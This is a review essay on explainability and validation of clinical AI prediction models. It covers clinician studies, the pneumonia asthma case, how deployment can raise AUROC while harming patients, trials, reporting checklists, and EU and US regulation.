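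*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that nearly all kinds of explanation change how much clinicians rely on AI advice, but don't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. Relying more on the advice is useful when doctors ignore a good model, as in the brain scan trial, but dangerous when they already follow a flawed one. None of these experiments measured what happened to patients.

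### Information about similar cases

A different approach is to tell users how well the model has done before. In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), Gurney, Wang and colleagues compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance in a controlled study with 272 participants. Stating overall accuracy, which they call the most common practice, did not improve decisions. Participants made better decisions when told how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases, and this information was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

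The article is about physicians, but its abstract does not say that the 272 participants were physicians, so the result needs confirmation with doctors in clinical work. The participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better, so a satisfaction questionnaire would probably have missed the benefit.

This kind of information can come from the subgroup tables that evaluators already produce. For the network that detected collapsed lungs, a doctor could read that its positive results were right much less often in patients without a chest drain. She would then have a reason to doubt a positive result in such a patient, which she would not get from the network's overall score or a heat map. The hospital needs enough earlier patients of the same kind for the figure to be reliable, and someone has to decide which patients count as similar.

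### What doctors and patients want

In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026) interviewed six health professionals and surveyed 41. Asked directly what would make them trust a system, respondents placed clinical validation and the risk of bias above explainability, but they still wanted explanations to support their own reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the Spanish ratings, in which explainability counted for much more than accuracy. Perhaps people know that validation should matter most, yet respond to an explanation when they see one. The two studies also asked different people different questions.

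In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians asked for guidance on using a model's predictions in their daily work, while the AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance scores.

The need for explanations also depends on the decision and the user's experience. Nurses and doctors interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman et al., 2026) saw less need for an explanation when an AI allocates beds than when it distinguishes pneumonia from a similar lung disease. A senior nurse thought junior staff needed explanations most. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter for initial trust, but matter less as users learn from experience whether a tool is useful.

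One senior doctor in those interviews preferred an explanation because it "fits with my ground truth". But a doctor who has made the same mistake as the model would find its explanation especially convincing.

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, 3,000 US respondents chose between medical visits with different kinds of AI. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), accuracy mattered more than any other attribute, and people were 18.4% more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. The attributes covered data quality, performance, governance and oversight by a clinician, so the survey does not show how patients would trade accuracy against a better explanation.

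Patients may prefer a different kind of explanation from the one their doctor wants. In the scenario study reported in *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-in patients were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. A counterfactual seems to be advice on what to change, so a doctor who passes one on should also say whether treatment is known to lower the risk itself.

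## Whether evidence of benefit can replace explanation

Since explanations don't reliably help doctors spot a model's errors, a hospital might ignore them and ask only whether the model works. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time.

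### Three arguments for validation

The best-known case against relying on explanations comes from Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. Their argument has four steps:

1. An explanation can justify acting on a prediction for one patient only if the doctor can tell whether the explanation is sound.
2. With current methods she usually can't, so she falls back on intuition.
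3. Current explanations therefore cannot justify a decision about one patient.
4. People want explanations because they want safe and effective models, and rigorous validation tests for that more directly.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept the second step for images. If a heat map marks a kidney, a radiologist cannot know whether the network recognized the kidney or responded to something else in the same place. But they argue that health records are different because each input has a plain meaning. A doctor who sees that body mass index and glucose raised an estimate can judge whether that makes sense. She may also distrust a low estimate if the explanation shows that the model treated a worrying blood test as harmless.

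This reply only partly works. The doctor can judge whether glucose is a sensible reason for the prediction, but she can't tell whether the model used it. SHAP can attribute part of the prediction to an input that the model never uses, even when every input has a name.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that explanations can do harm. They say a post-hoc method fits a simple second model to the original model's outputs, so the reasons it gives may not be the real ones. A doctor who reads them gains "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how the model works. They add that if regulators required every model to be explainable, developers might have to give up complex models that are more accurate on images or genetic data. They would prefer more clinical trials of higher-risk devices and letting doctors rerun a model with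 different inputs.

Their description fits LIME better than it fits gradient-based saliency maps, which come from the network's own calculations but can also mislead. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation can improve users' working knowledge of a model and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Experiments support this only in part. Written reasons helped radiology physicians in one study but not primary care physicians in another.

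The third argument starts from ordinary medical practice. Blackman and Veerapen describe the ethicist Alex John London as a figurehead of this side of the debate. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors rightly use treatments that nobody fully understands, such as lithium for mood disorders, if testing shows that they work.
2. An accurate model that nobody can explain is in the same position.
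3. A less accurate model misses more disease and leads to more needless treatment.
4. Preferring a less accurate model because it is easier to explain therefore harms patients.

Medical history gives some support to the view that evidence of benefit can replace explanation, because plausible theories have often turned out to be wrong. For a long time, surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually proved the theory false.

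Blackman and Veerapen quote one objection, that a drug's effect carries over to new hospitals better than a model's performance does. A model for diabetic retinopathy surpassed eye specialists during development, but poor lighting in a hospital in Thailand produced many images it could not grade. Blackman and Veerapen answer that such limits come from the training data, and that doctors can learn about them from an open account of how developers built and tested the model. This seems right, since a heat map on a well-lit image would not have warned anyone about the lighting. Cinà and colleagues object to comparing models with drugs at all. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because users of complex tools need some knowledge of how those tools fail.

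A larger problem with the comparison is that drug trials measure what happens to patients, whereas hospitals generally adopt a prediction model because of its accuracy in validation studies, according to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025). London's second premise holds only for models that have passed a similar test of patient outcomes.

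### The model that rated asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

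The researchers also tried a method that learns readable rules. One rule it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to choose outpatients would have withheld the care that kept these people alive.

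The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma input, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive treatment, in which case a network could have rated pregnancy as protective. The researchers judged the networks too risky and chose logistic regression for real patients. The regression model had also learned to treat asthma as lowering the risk, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

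Two decades later, Caruana's team went back to data from 14,199 of these patients, 11% of whom had died. They used a generalized additive model, which draws a separate curve for each input and adds up the curves' values for the patient:

$$g(p) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, and $g$ converts it to a scale on which the contributions add up. Each $f_j$ is the curve for one input, and each $f_{ij}$ is a chart for two inputs that act together. The model used only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor could look through all of its 56 curves and charts.

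Asthma again lowered the estimated risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that all three did so because such patients receive care earlier and more aggressively. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk, adds heart disease to the list. Nobody had noticed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease in the 1990s, because the earlier method produced no rules about them.

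More of the usual validation would not have exposed the error. The asthma patients in the test data had received intensive care too, so a model that rated asthma as protective would predict their outcomes better than a corrected one. The same would happen at any other hospital with the same admission practice.

A readable rule was useful here even if, as a defender of unexplained models can argue, the networks correctly predicted who dies under usual care and the mistake was to use those predictions to decide who can safely go without it. The researchers had planned all along to use the models for admission decisions, and the rule alerted them to the problem. But the rule did not show them how much asthma raises the risk. The data contained few people with asthma who had gone without intensive care, so a doctor who redraws the curve has to estimate this from other knowledge.

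### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

Rudin concludes from cases like this that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, meaning models too complex or too secret for anyone to follow. Her position is much easier to accept if interpretable models are equally accurate. Caruana's team compared AUROCs on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

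| Model | Can a person read it? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairwise interactions did about as well as the best black box on both tasks. The 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so the network would be level with the additive model. These differences are small, and the pneumonia test set had roughly 470 deaths, so the order of the models could partly be due to chance. But on the other pneumonia dataset, logistic regression trailed the network by 0.09. A developer who compares a network only with plain regression may therefore overestimate how much performance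 is lost by using an interpretable model.

Many developers never properly compare interpretable models with black boxes. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning do not attempt an interpretable model. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) considers building interpretable models more promising than explaining black boxes or relying on their tested performance.

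The evidence is strongest for patient records with a moderate number of named inputs. Babic and colleagues agree that complex models often have little advantage there, but expect a real loss of accuracy from using simpler models on images and genetic sequences. They would accept such a loss if a hospital had too few dialysis machines and allocated them by predicted kidney damage, because fairness would then require clear rules set in advance.

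The people who read an interpretable model also have to notice its mistakes. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, describes an experiment in which people were less likely to catch obvious errors when they could see the model's formula. The pneumonia researchers studied their models at length before any patient was involved, but a doctor with a few minutes for each patient might miss the error they found.

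### A harmful model with a rising AUROC

Validation after deployment can also mislead. In an example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise using it less. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients who are likely to live long enough to justify the side effects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre is now withholding treatment from the patients who would benefit.

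Some invented numbers show what happens to the AUROC:

| | Fast-growing tumour | Slow-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Alive after six months with radiotherapy | 40 | 70 |
| Alive after six months without it | 20 | 70 |

While everyone receives radiotherapy, 110 of the 200 patients survive. Trained on these outcomes, the model predicts a 40% chance of survival with a fast-growing tumour and 70% with a slow-growing one. The centre then gives radiotherapy only to patients whose predicted chance is above 50%, so those with fast-growing tumours no longer get it. In the next group of 200 similar patients, only 90 survive.

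The AUROC again comes from counting pairs, here of one survivor and one patient who died, with ties as half:

| | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors (slow + fast) | 70 + 40 = 110 | 70 + 20 = 90 |
| Deaths (slow + fast) | 30 + 60 = 90 | 30 + 80 = 110 |
| All pairs | 110 × 90 = 9,900 | 90 × 110 = 9,900 |
| Correct pairs | 70 × 60 = 4,200 | 70 × 80 = 5,600 |
| Tied pairs | 70 × 30 + 40 × 60 = 4,500 | 70 × 30 + 20 × 80 = 3,700 |
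| AUROC | (4,200 + 2,250) / 9,900 = 0.65 | (5,600 + 1,850) / 9,900 = 0.75 |

Using the model has caused 20 additional deaths, while its AUROC has risen from 0.65 to 0.75. Withholding treatment from the group with the worse outlook widened the survival gap between the groups, which made survivors easier to distinguish from patients who died.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a hospital that used to treat everyone and then withdraws treatment from the group with the poorer predicted outcome. They prove that if the treatment harms neither group, this change can never lower the model's AUROC, however well or badly the model predicted beforehand. In their simulations, harmful models appeared even with moderate treatment effects, and in some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

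Conversely, a useful model's AUROC can fall once doctors act on its predictions. Suppose 100 people have a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk. Guided by the model, doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. Heart attacks fall from 40 to 25, but the AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the groups' risks are now closer, at 15% and 10%. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC might withdraw this model, even though it would keep the radiotherapy model.

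The proofs assume two kinds of patients, a past policy of treating everyone or no one, and doctors who always follow the threshold. Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions, so a change in AUROC after deployment does not by itself show whether patients are better or worse off.

### Calibration before and after deployment

Checking calibration would have revealed a problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model estimated that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. The usual remedy is to update the model with recent data. The updated model would be perfectly calibrated, with an estimate of 20% for these patients. That is still below the threshold, so the centre would go on withholding the treatment that could help them.

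Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a more general result about calibration. Let $f(x)$ be the model's estimate for patients with inputs $x$, and let $s_0(x)$ and $s_1(x)$ be their actual survival rates before and after deployment. In the two-group setting, a model that is calibrated both times satisfies

$$f(x) = s_0(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x) = s_1(x), \quad\text{so}\quad s_0(x) = s_1(x)$$

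Survival has not changed for either kind of patient. So either the model did not change anyone's treatment, or the changes did not affect survival.

The researchers go too far in calling such a model useless for treatment decisions, because the proof concerns only the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose the centre had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, who gained nothing from it. Survival would have stayed at 110 and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects. The proof also doesn't count against good calibration in a study where doctors cannot see the estimates, because the model cannot affect treatment there.

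### What a randomized trial measures

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomized trial the best test of whether a model helps. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or teams get access to the model, then compare their patients' average outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. If they randomized patients instead, a doctor might apply what she had learned from the model to patients in the control group. Simply comparing outcomes before and after the model is introduced is less reliable, because other things at the hospital may also have changed.

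Such a trial measures the effect of giving doctors the model. The result depends on the model's accuracy, whether doctors read its output, what they do in response and whether the treatment works. In the radiotherapy example, 55% of patients would survive if their doctors did not have the model, and 45% if their doctors had it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 390 patients in each group, and more in practice because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

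*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) reports a trial with death as the main outcome, involving 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. A neural network used hospital patients' ECGs to estimate their risk of dying, and the system warned doctors about those at high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients had died in the group with alerts and 4.3% in the control group. The death rate was 17% lower with alerts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 30%, so there is evidence of a benefit, though it is not overwhelming. The reduction occurred mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, who also received more intensive care when their doctors got alerts.

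London's comparison with drugs requires this kind of evidence, but many trials measure something less direct. For example, trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index found that patients spent fewer minutes with low blood pressure, which does not necessarily mean less damage to the kidneys or heart.

Cinà and colleagues point out that trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can quickly become outdated. The last problem is worse for software than for drugs, because a developer can replace a model soon after its trial ends, whereas lithium is the same substance it was fifty years ago.

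### One patient and the average

The ECG alerts prevented about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. If they harmed nobody, 957 of every 1,000 patients would have survived anyway and 36 died despite the alerts. The trial cannot show which seven the alerts saved. It also cannot rule out that the alerts saved ten people and led to the deaths of three others, for instance through complications of intensive care.

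If a doctor knows nothing about her patient that sets him apart from the people in the trial, she can do no better than follow the policy that worked on average. But she may know, for example, that his ECG has looked abnormal for years because of a harmless condition. She would then want to know whether the network had wrongly treated that condition as a sign of danger. She cannot learn this from the trial's average result, or reliably from a saliency map.

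One critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote sees an important difference between lithium and a model: a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which factors she has weighed, so she can withhold it from a patient whose age or ethnicity was rare in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can equally compare her patient with the people in a model's training data. She can do so for age and ethnicity if the developer publishes the figures, but for the man with the harmless condition, she would need results from other patients who have it.

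A good trial showing that a model benefits patients can replace explanation as a reason for a hospital to adopt it. Doctors can't learn from the trial when to override the model for a particular patient, but they can't reliably learn that from most current explanations either.

### Explanations as a tool for auditors

The two sides disagree much less about explanations for people who build and test models. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Ghassemi thinks doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, and explanations should be used to audit and monitor models for flaws and bias. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers can use approximate explanations to form hypotheses, which they can then test. Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers could use explanations to reject implausible models before a trial, and researchers could use them to decide which patient characteristics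 to balance between the trial's groups.

Rejecting a bad model before a trial can spare patients harm. A trial of the uncorrected pneumonia model might have revealed the asthma error only after people with asthma had died at home. But it is unclear how often explanations catch such errors. In a 2022 version of *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà's team wrote that explanations lead developers to discard the vast majority of models before testing, and called explainability "our main tool against loss of control". In the 2025 version, they say only that developers may discard some models this way, and call explainability "a useful tool".

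An imperfect explanation is more useful to an auditor than to a doctor. The doctor has one patient and little time, so a wrong explanation can lead directly to a wrong decision. The auditor can treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it on hundreds of cases, as researchers did when they swapped the side markers on COVID-19 radiographs, and she loses only some time if it is wrong.

She has to run that check even when an explanation looks reasonable. In the pneumonia model, cancer strongly raised the estimated risk of death, which agrees with medical knowledge, so Caruana's team had no reason to question it. But if hospitals had treated pneumonia less aggressively in people with advanced cancer, part of that risk would have come from the hospitals' decisions, and the curve for cancer would have looked just as plausible.

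## What reporting guidelines, regulators and law require

Most hospitals cannot audit a model themselves, so they depend on what its developers publish or have to disclose. To judge a model's estimate for one patient, a doctor would want to know how well the model is calibrated, how it performs on similar patients, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether any explanation accurately reflects how the model produced it. None of the four main guidelines for research on medical AI covers all of these.

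### Guidelines for published studies

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or evaluate any type of prediction model. One item covers the choice of performance measures, with calibration and clinical utility among the examples. Researchers should also report results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and provide the full model as a formula, code or interface, which would let outsiders test explanations of it. No item covers explanations or the uncertainty of an individual patient's estimate. Gary Collins and Richard Riley, who helped write the checklist, argued a year later that every model should come with a measure of that uncertainty.

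TRIPOD+AI covers only what researchers disclose, so a study that reports terrible calibration can comply fully. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) gives reviewers a tool for judging a study's quality, with 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how evaluators tested it. Moons and colleagues separate the two because a sound evaluation can give trustworthy results for a badly built model. One question is whether evaluators measured performance appropriately, for example by calibration, discrimination and net benefit. Another is whether the model's inputs are available when doctors are supposed to use it. A reviewer applying that question to the first Epic sepsis model should examine its use of antibiotic orders as an input.

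DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the stage when clinicians first use a system on a small number of real patients. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reprints its checklist of 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. Under DECIDE-AI, researchers should report how often users agreed with the system and why they departed from its advice. This is the closest any of the four guidelines comes to addressing appropriate reliance, but the agreement rate is hard to interpret unless researchers report it separately for correct and incorrect advice.

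For randomized trials, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 14 items to the standard CONSORT checklist to create CONSORT-AI. Researchers should specify the AI's output, explain how it contributed to decisions, and describe any analysis of its errors or justify not having one. The guideline's glossary counts a saliency map as a form of output, so a trial report should mention a map that doctors saw, but it doesn't have to show that the map was faithful.

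| Guideline | Calibration | Subgroup results | Uncertainty for one patient | Tests of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Named as an example | Yes, with confidence intervals | No | No |
| PROBAST+AI | Named as an example | Only as part of fairness | No | No |
| DECIDE-AI | No | Yes, for subgroups chosen in advance | No | No |
| CONSORT-AI | No | Yes, if the researchers analysed them | No | No |

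All four set minimum requirements, and researchers can report more. Collins and colleagues did not consider large language models when they wrote TRIPOD+AI, though they think many of its principles apply to these models.

### The CLIX-M checklist

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, try to fill the gap on explanations. Their checklist, published in June 2025, has 14 items in four groups:

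| Group | Items | What researchers should report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 1 | What the explanations are for |
| Clinical attributes | 2–4 | Relevance to the task, coherence with medical reasoning, usefulness for action |
| Decision attributes | 5–9 | Correctness, confidence, consistency, any combination of several explanation methods, causal validity |
| Model attributes | 10–14 | Links to the patient's course, bias, causes of errors, overall interpretation, limitations |

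Clinicians rate each of the three clinical attributes on a four-point scale, for example from "not actionable" to "highly actionable". Brankovic and colleagues recommend using several raters, because experts reason differently. They advise against adding up the three ratings, because an explanation can be relevant without being actionable.

Correctness is the share of explanations that match a known right answer. For images, researchers can measure it by overlap with an expert's outline or by the hit rate. To measure confidence, they recompute the explanations on resampled data or retrained models and report how much each input's importance varies. Consistency covers how sensitive the explanations are to design choices, whether different methods pick the same inputs across all patients, and whether the methods agree on the direction of each input's effect for a single patient.

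Correctness in CLIX-M mostly means plausibility, because explanations are compared with medical knowledge rather than with how the model behaves. None of the 14 items requires researchers to change an input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The suggested confidence measures describe an input's average importance over many patients, so the explanation for one patient could be much less certain.

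Brankovic and colleagues recommend that dashboards show only highly relevant inputs that staff can act on, with others, such as length of stay, as optional context at most. This could make explanations less faithful. If a long stay was the main reason for an alarm, a nurse who saw only the remaining inputs would misunderstand why it sounded.

The checklist is provisional. It is based on a qualitative study and recent literature, and has not yet gone through a Delphi process, in which a large panel of experts votes on each item over several rounds. TRIPOD+AI went through two such rounds, with 170 and 200 participants.

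### CLIX-M applied to a deterioration alarm

An invented hospital alarm warns nurses that a patient is getting worse and shows the three inputs that contributed most. Researchers apply some of the CLIX-M items to 100 correct alarms and 100 false ones:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help nurses decide what to check first |
| Clinical ratings | Three doctors rate breathing rate highly on all three scales, and length of stay as relevant but not actionable |
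| Correctness | The top input matches the cause that doctors later established in 70 of the 100 correct alarms (70%) |
| Confidence | Breathing rate is among the two most important inputs in 48 of 50 retrained models |
| Consistency | Two explanation methods share two of their top three inputs on average, and agree on the direction of effect for 90% of inputs |
| Causes of errors | Length of stay is the top input in 40% of false alarms and 10% of correct ones |

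The last row is the most useful to the developers. It suggests that the model gives too much weight to long stays, and they can test this by shortening the stay in a patient's record and running the model again.

The alarm could achieve the other reassuring results even if the model ignored breathing rate and relied on oxygen flow instead. An attribution method could still give breathing rate a large share, because the two vary together. Doctors would find this explanation sensible, and it could remain stable from one retraining to the next.

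Brankovic and colleagues are not very concerned about this kind of confusion, because both inputs point to a breathing problem. That is reasonable for a nurse deciding what to check first, but a technician who needs to know which faulty sensor would silence the alarm would have to change each input separately.

### How often studies comply

Compliance varies widely between kinds of study. The review *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* found 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI. Median compliance with the guideline was 90%, although researchers reported using it in only 10 trials and only 3 of 52 journals endorsed or required it. Researchers often did not state which version of the algorithm they had tested, so hospitals cannot tell whether those trials' results apply to the software they are about to buy.

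Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues scored 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, against the DECIDE-AI guideline. On average, the studies reported 85% of the general items but only 30% of those specific to AI. No study cited the guideline, but nine of the 19 were published before it existed. The reviewers counted a study as an early clinical evaluation if patients had given informed consent. Some of the 19 seem to have compared algorithms without any doctor using them, and these would have had little to report about users. The low score on AI-specific items is therefore partly due to a poor match between the studies and the checklist.

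Moons and colleagues cite reviews that found most studies of AI prediction models were poorly reported and at high risk of bias. Common reasons were small samples, poor handling of missing data, overfitting and inadequate measurement of performance. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues argue in a June 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, that researchers still neglect calibration, uncertainty and external validation. They want leading journals to reject studies that omit them. The editorial doesn't include a new count of how many studies fall short, but rejection would be more forceful than another voluntary checklist.

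### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives some of these requirements legal force. It classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Three articles in the text adopted in 2024 most directly concern the individual patient.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to give hospitals instructions that state the system's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for "specific persons or groups of persons". Where applicable, the instructions must also describe any information the system can provide to help explain its output. The article does not require anyone to test whether such explanations are faithful.

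Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. Experiments with clinicians give reason to doubt that an explanation alone achieves this. For example, heat maps did not reliably keep hospital clinicians from being misled by biased models.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organization that used the AI must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage and eligibility for public health services. AI in a medical device is generally high-risk under a different part of the Act, so if an AI misreads a patient's scan, the patient usually has no right to an explanation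 under Article 86.

The EU AI Act's duties on transparency and human oversight do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027 under the 2024 text, but a 2026 amendment postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III uses and August 2028 as the second deadline. The European Commission had proposed August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. A separate duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026.

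The amendment kept the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers this a missed opportunity. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only provided more time.

### Predictive multiplicity as a legal measure

The AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" without defining accuracy. The Commission has told the bodies that write the technical standards to interpret accuracy as a system's ability to perform its intended task, and not to confuse it with "statistical accuracy", the usual score. In a February 2026 proposal, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues argue that this broader meaning includes performance for individuals. They point out that developers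 must document the system's accuracy for "specific persons".

Frohnapfel and colleagues use the conflict ratio, the share of comparably accurate models that disagree with the majority about one person. Developers would give hospitals a tool to calculate it for each new patient, and staff would look more closely at patients with a high ratio. The researchers acknowledge that this closer review goes beyond what the Act requires of hospitals.

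The calculation may require little enough computing for routine use. On a dataset about criminal reoffending, 500 simple decision trees gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, close to the 52% for all of the more than two million comparably good trees of that type. None of the datasets in the main experiments was medical.

The legal argument is weaker than it looks because Frohnapfel and colleagues leave out the words "or groups of persons" when they quote the Act. Under the full wording, a developer could argue that a table of results for men, women and several age groups is enough, and Article 13 requires even that only "when appropriate". The technical standards will matter more than either reading, because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Those standards were unfinished when the proposal appeared.

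The measure itself also has problems as a guide to one patient:

- In two of the experiments, a model counted as comparable if its accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the best. Some of the conflict could therefore come from models that no careful hospital would use.
- The comparison keeps the type of model fixed. In the ovarian cancer experiment, much of the uncertainty came from choices such as the type of model and the hospital that supplied the data.
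- If every model put a woman's risk between 9% and 11%, a 10% threshold could give her the maximum conflict ratio, although the models almost agree about her.
- A ratio of zero does not show that the prediction is right. Frohnapfel and colleagues themselves warn that it may only mean the set of models was too narrow.

Even so, the conflict ratio would tell a doctor something about her patient that none of the four research guidelines requires anyone to report.

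### Rules in the United States

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives recommendations to health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, it must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

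Software that fails these conditions may need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA authorized IDx-DR partly because of evidence from a clinical trial. Under US law, developers can therefore either provide a basis that doctors can review or provide evidence that satisfies the regulator.

The exemption works well for a short formula with familiar inputs, but less well for a complex model with an attribution chart, because a doctor can read the chart without being able to tell whether it accurately reflects how the model works. The law sets no test for whether such a chart is faithful to the model.

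The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance for AI that counts as a medical device recommends that developers report performance by subgroup and suggests summarizing the main facts about a model in a "model card". FDA guidance does not bind companies, though following it makes authorization easier.

A separate federal rule, finalized around the start of 2024, covers prediction tools built into certified health record systems. It required vendors to let users see 31 pieces of information about each tool they supply, including its intended use, its training data, and measures of validity and fairness. A vendor could state that it had no information for some of these, such as external validation results. In December 2025 the government proposed removing these requirements. Hospitals would then have to negotiate for the information in their contracts with vendors.

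### Utah's staged checks

Utah is relying on repeated checks by physicians in a pilot that began on 5 October 2026. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, an AI from Nolla Health may issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

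Some simple arithmetic shows how much such checks can establish. If physicians find no serious error in $n$ independent cases, the highest error rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This gives about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. For a cream that mainly risks irritating the skin, 0.6% may be acceptable, but it would be far too high for a drug that could kill.

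The limit also applies only to the average error rate over all patients. If 25 of the 500 had a rare skin condition that resembles acne, the error rate among them could still be 11% even if physicians found no errors. Physicians could reduce this uncertainty by reviewing more of the unusual cases instead of drawing every weekly sample at random. They also have to recognize the errors, which is difficult if they see only the photographs and answers that the AI saw.
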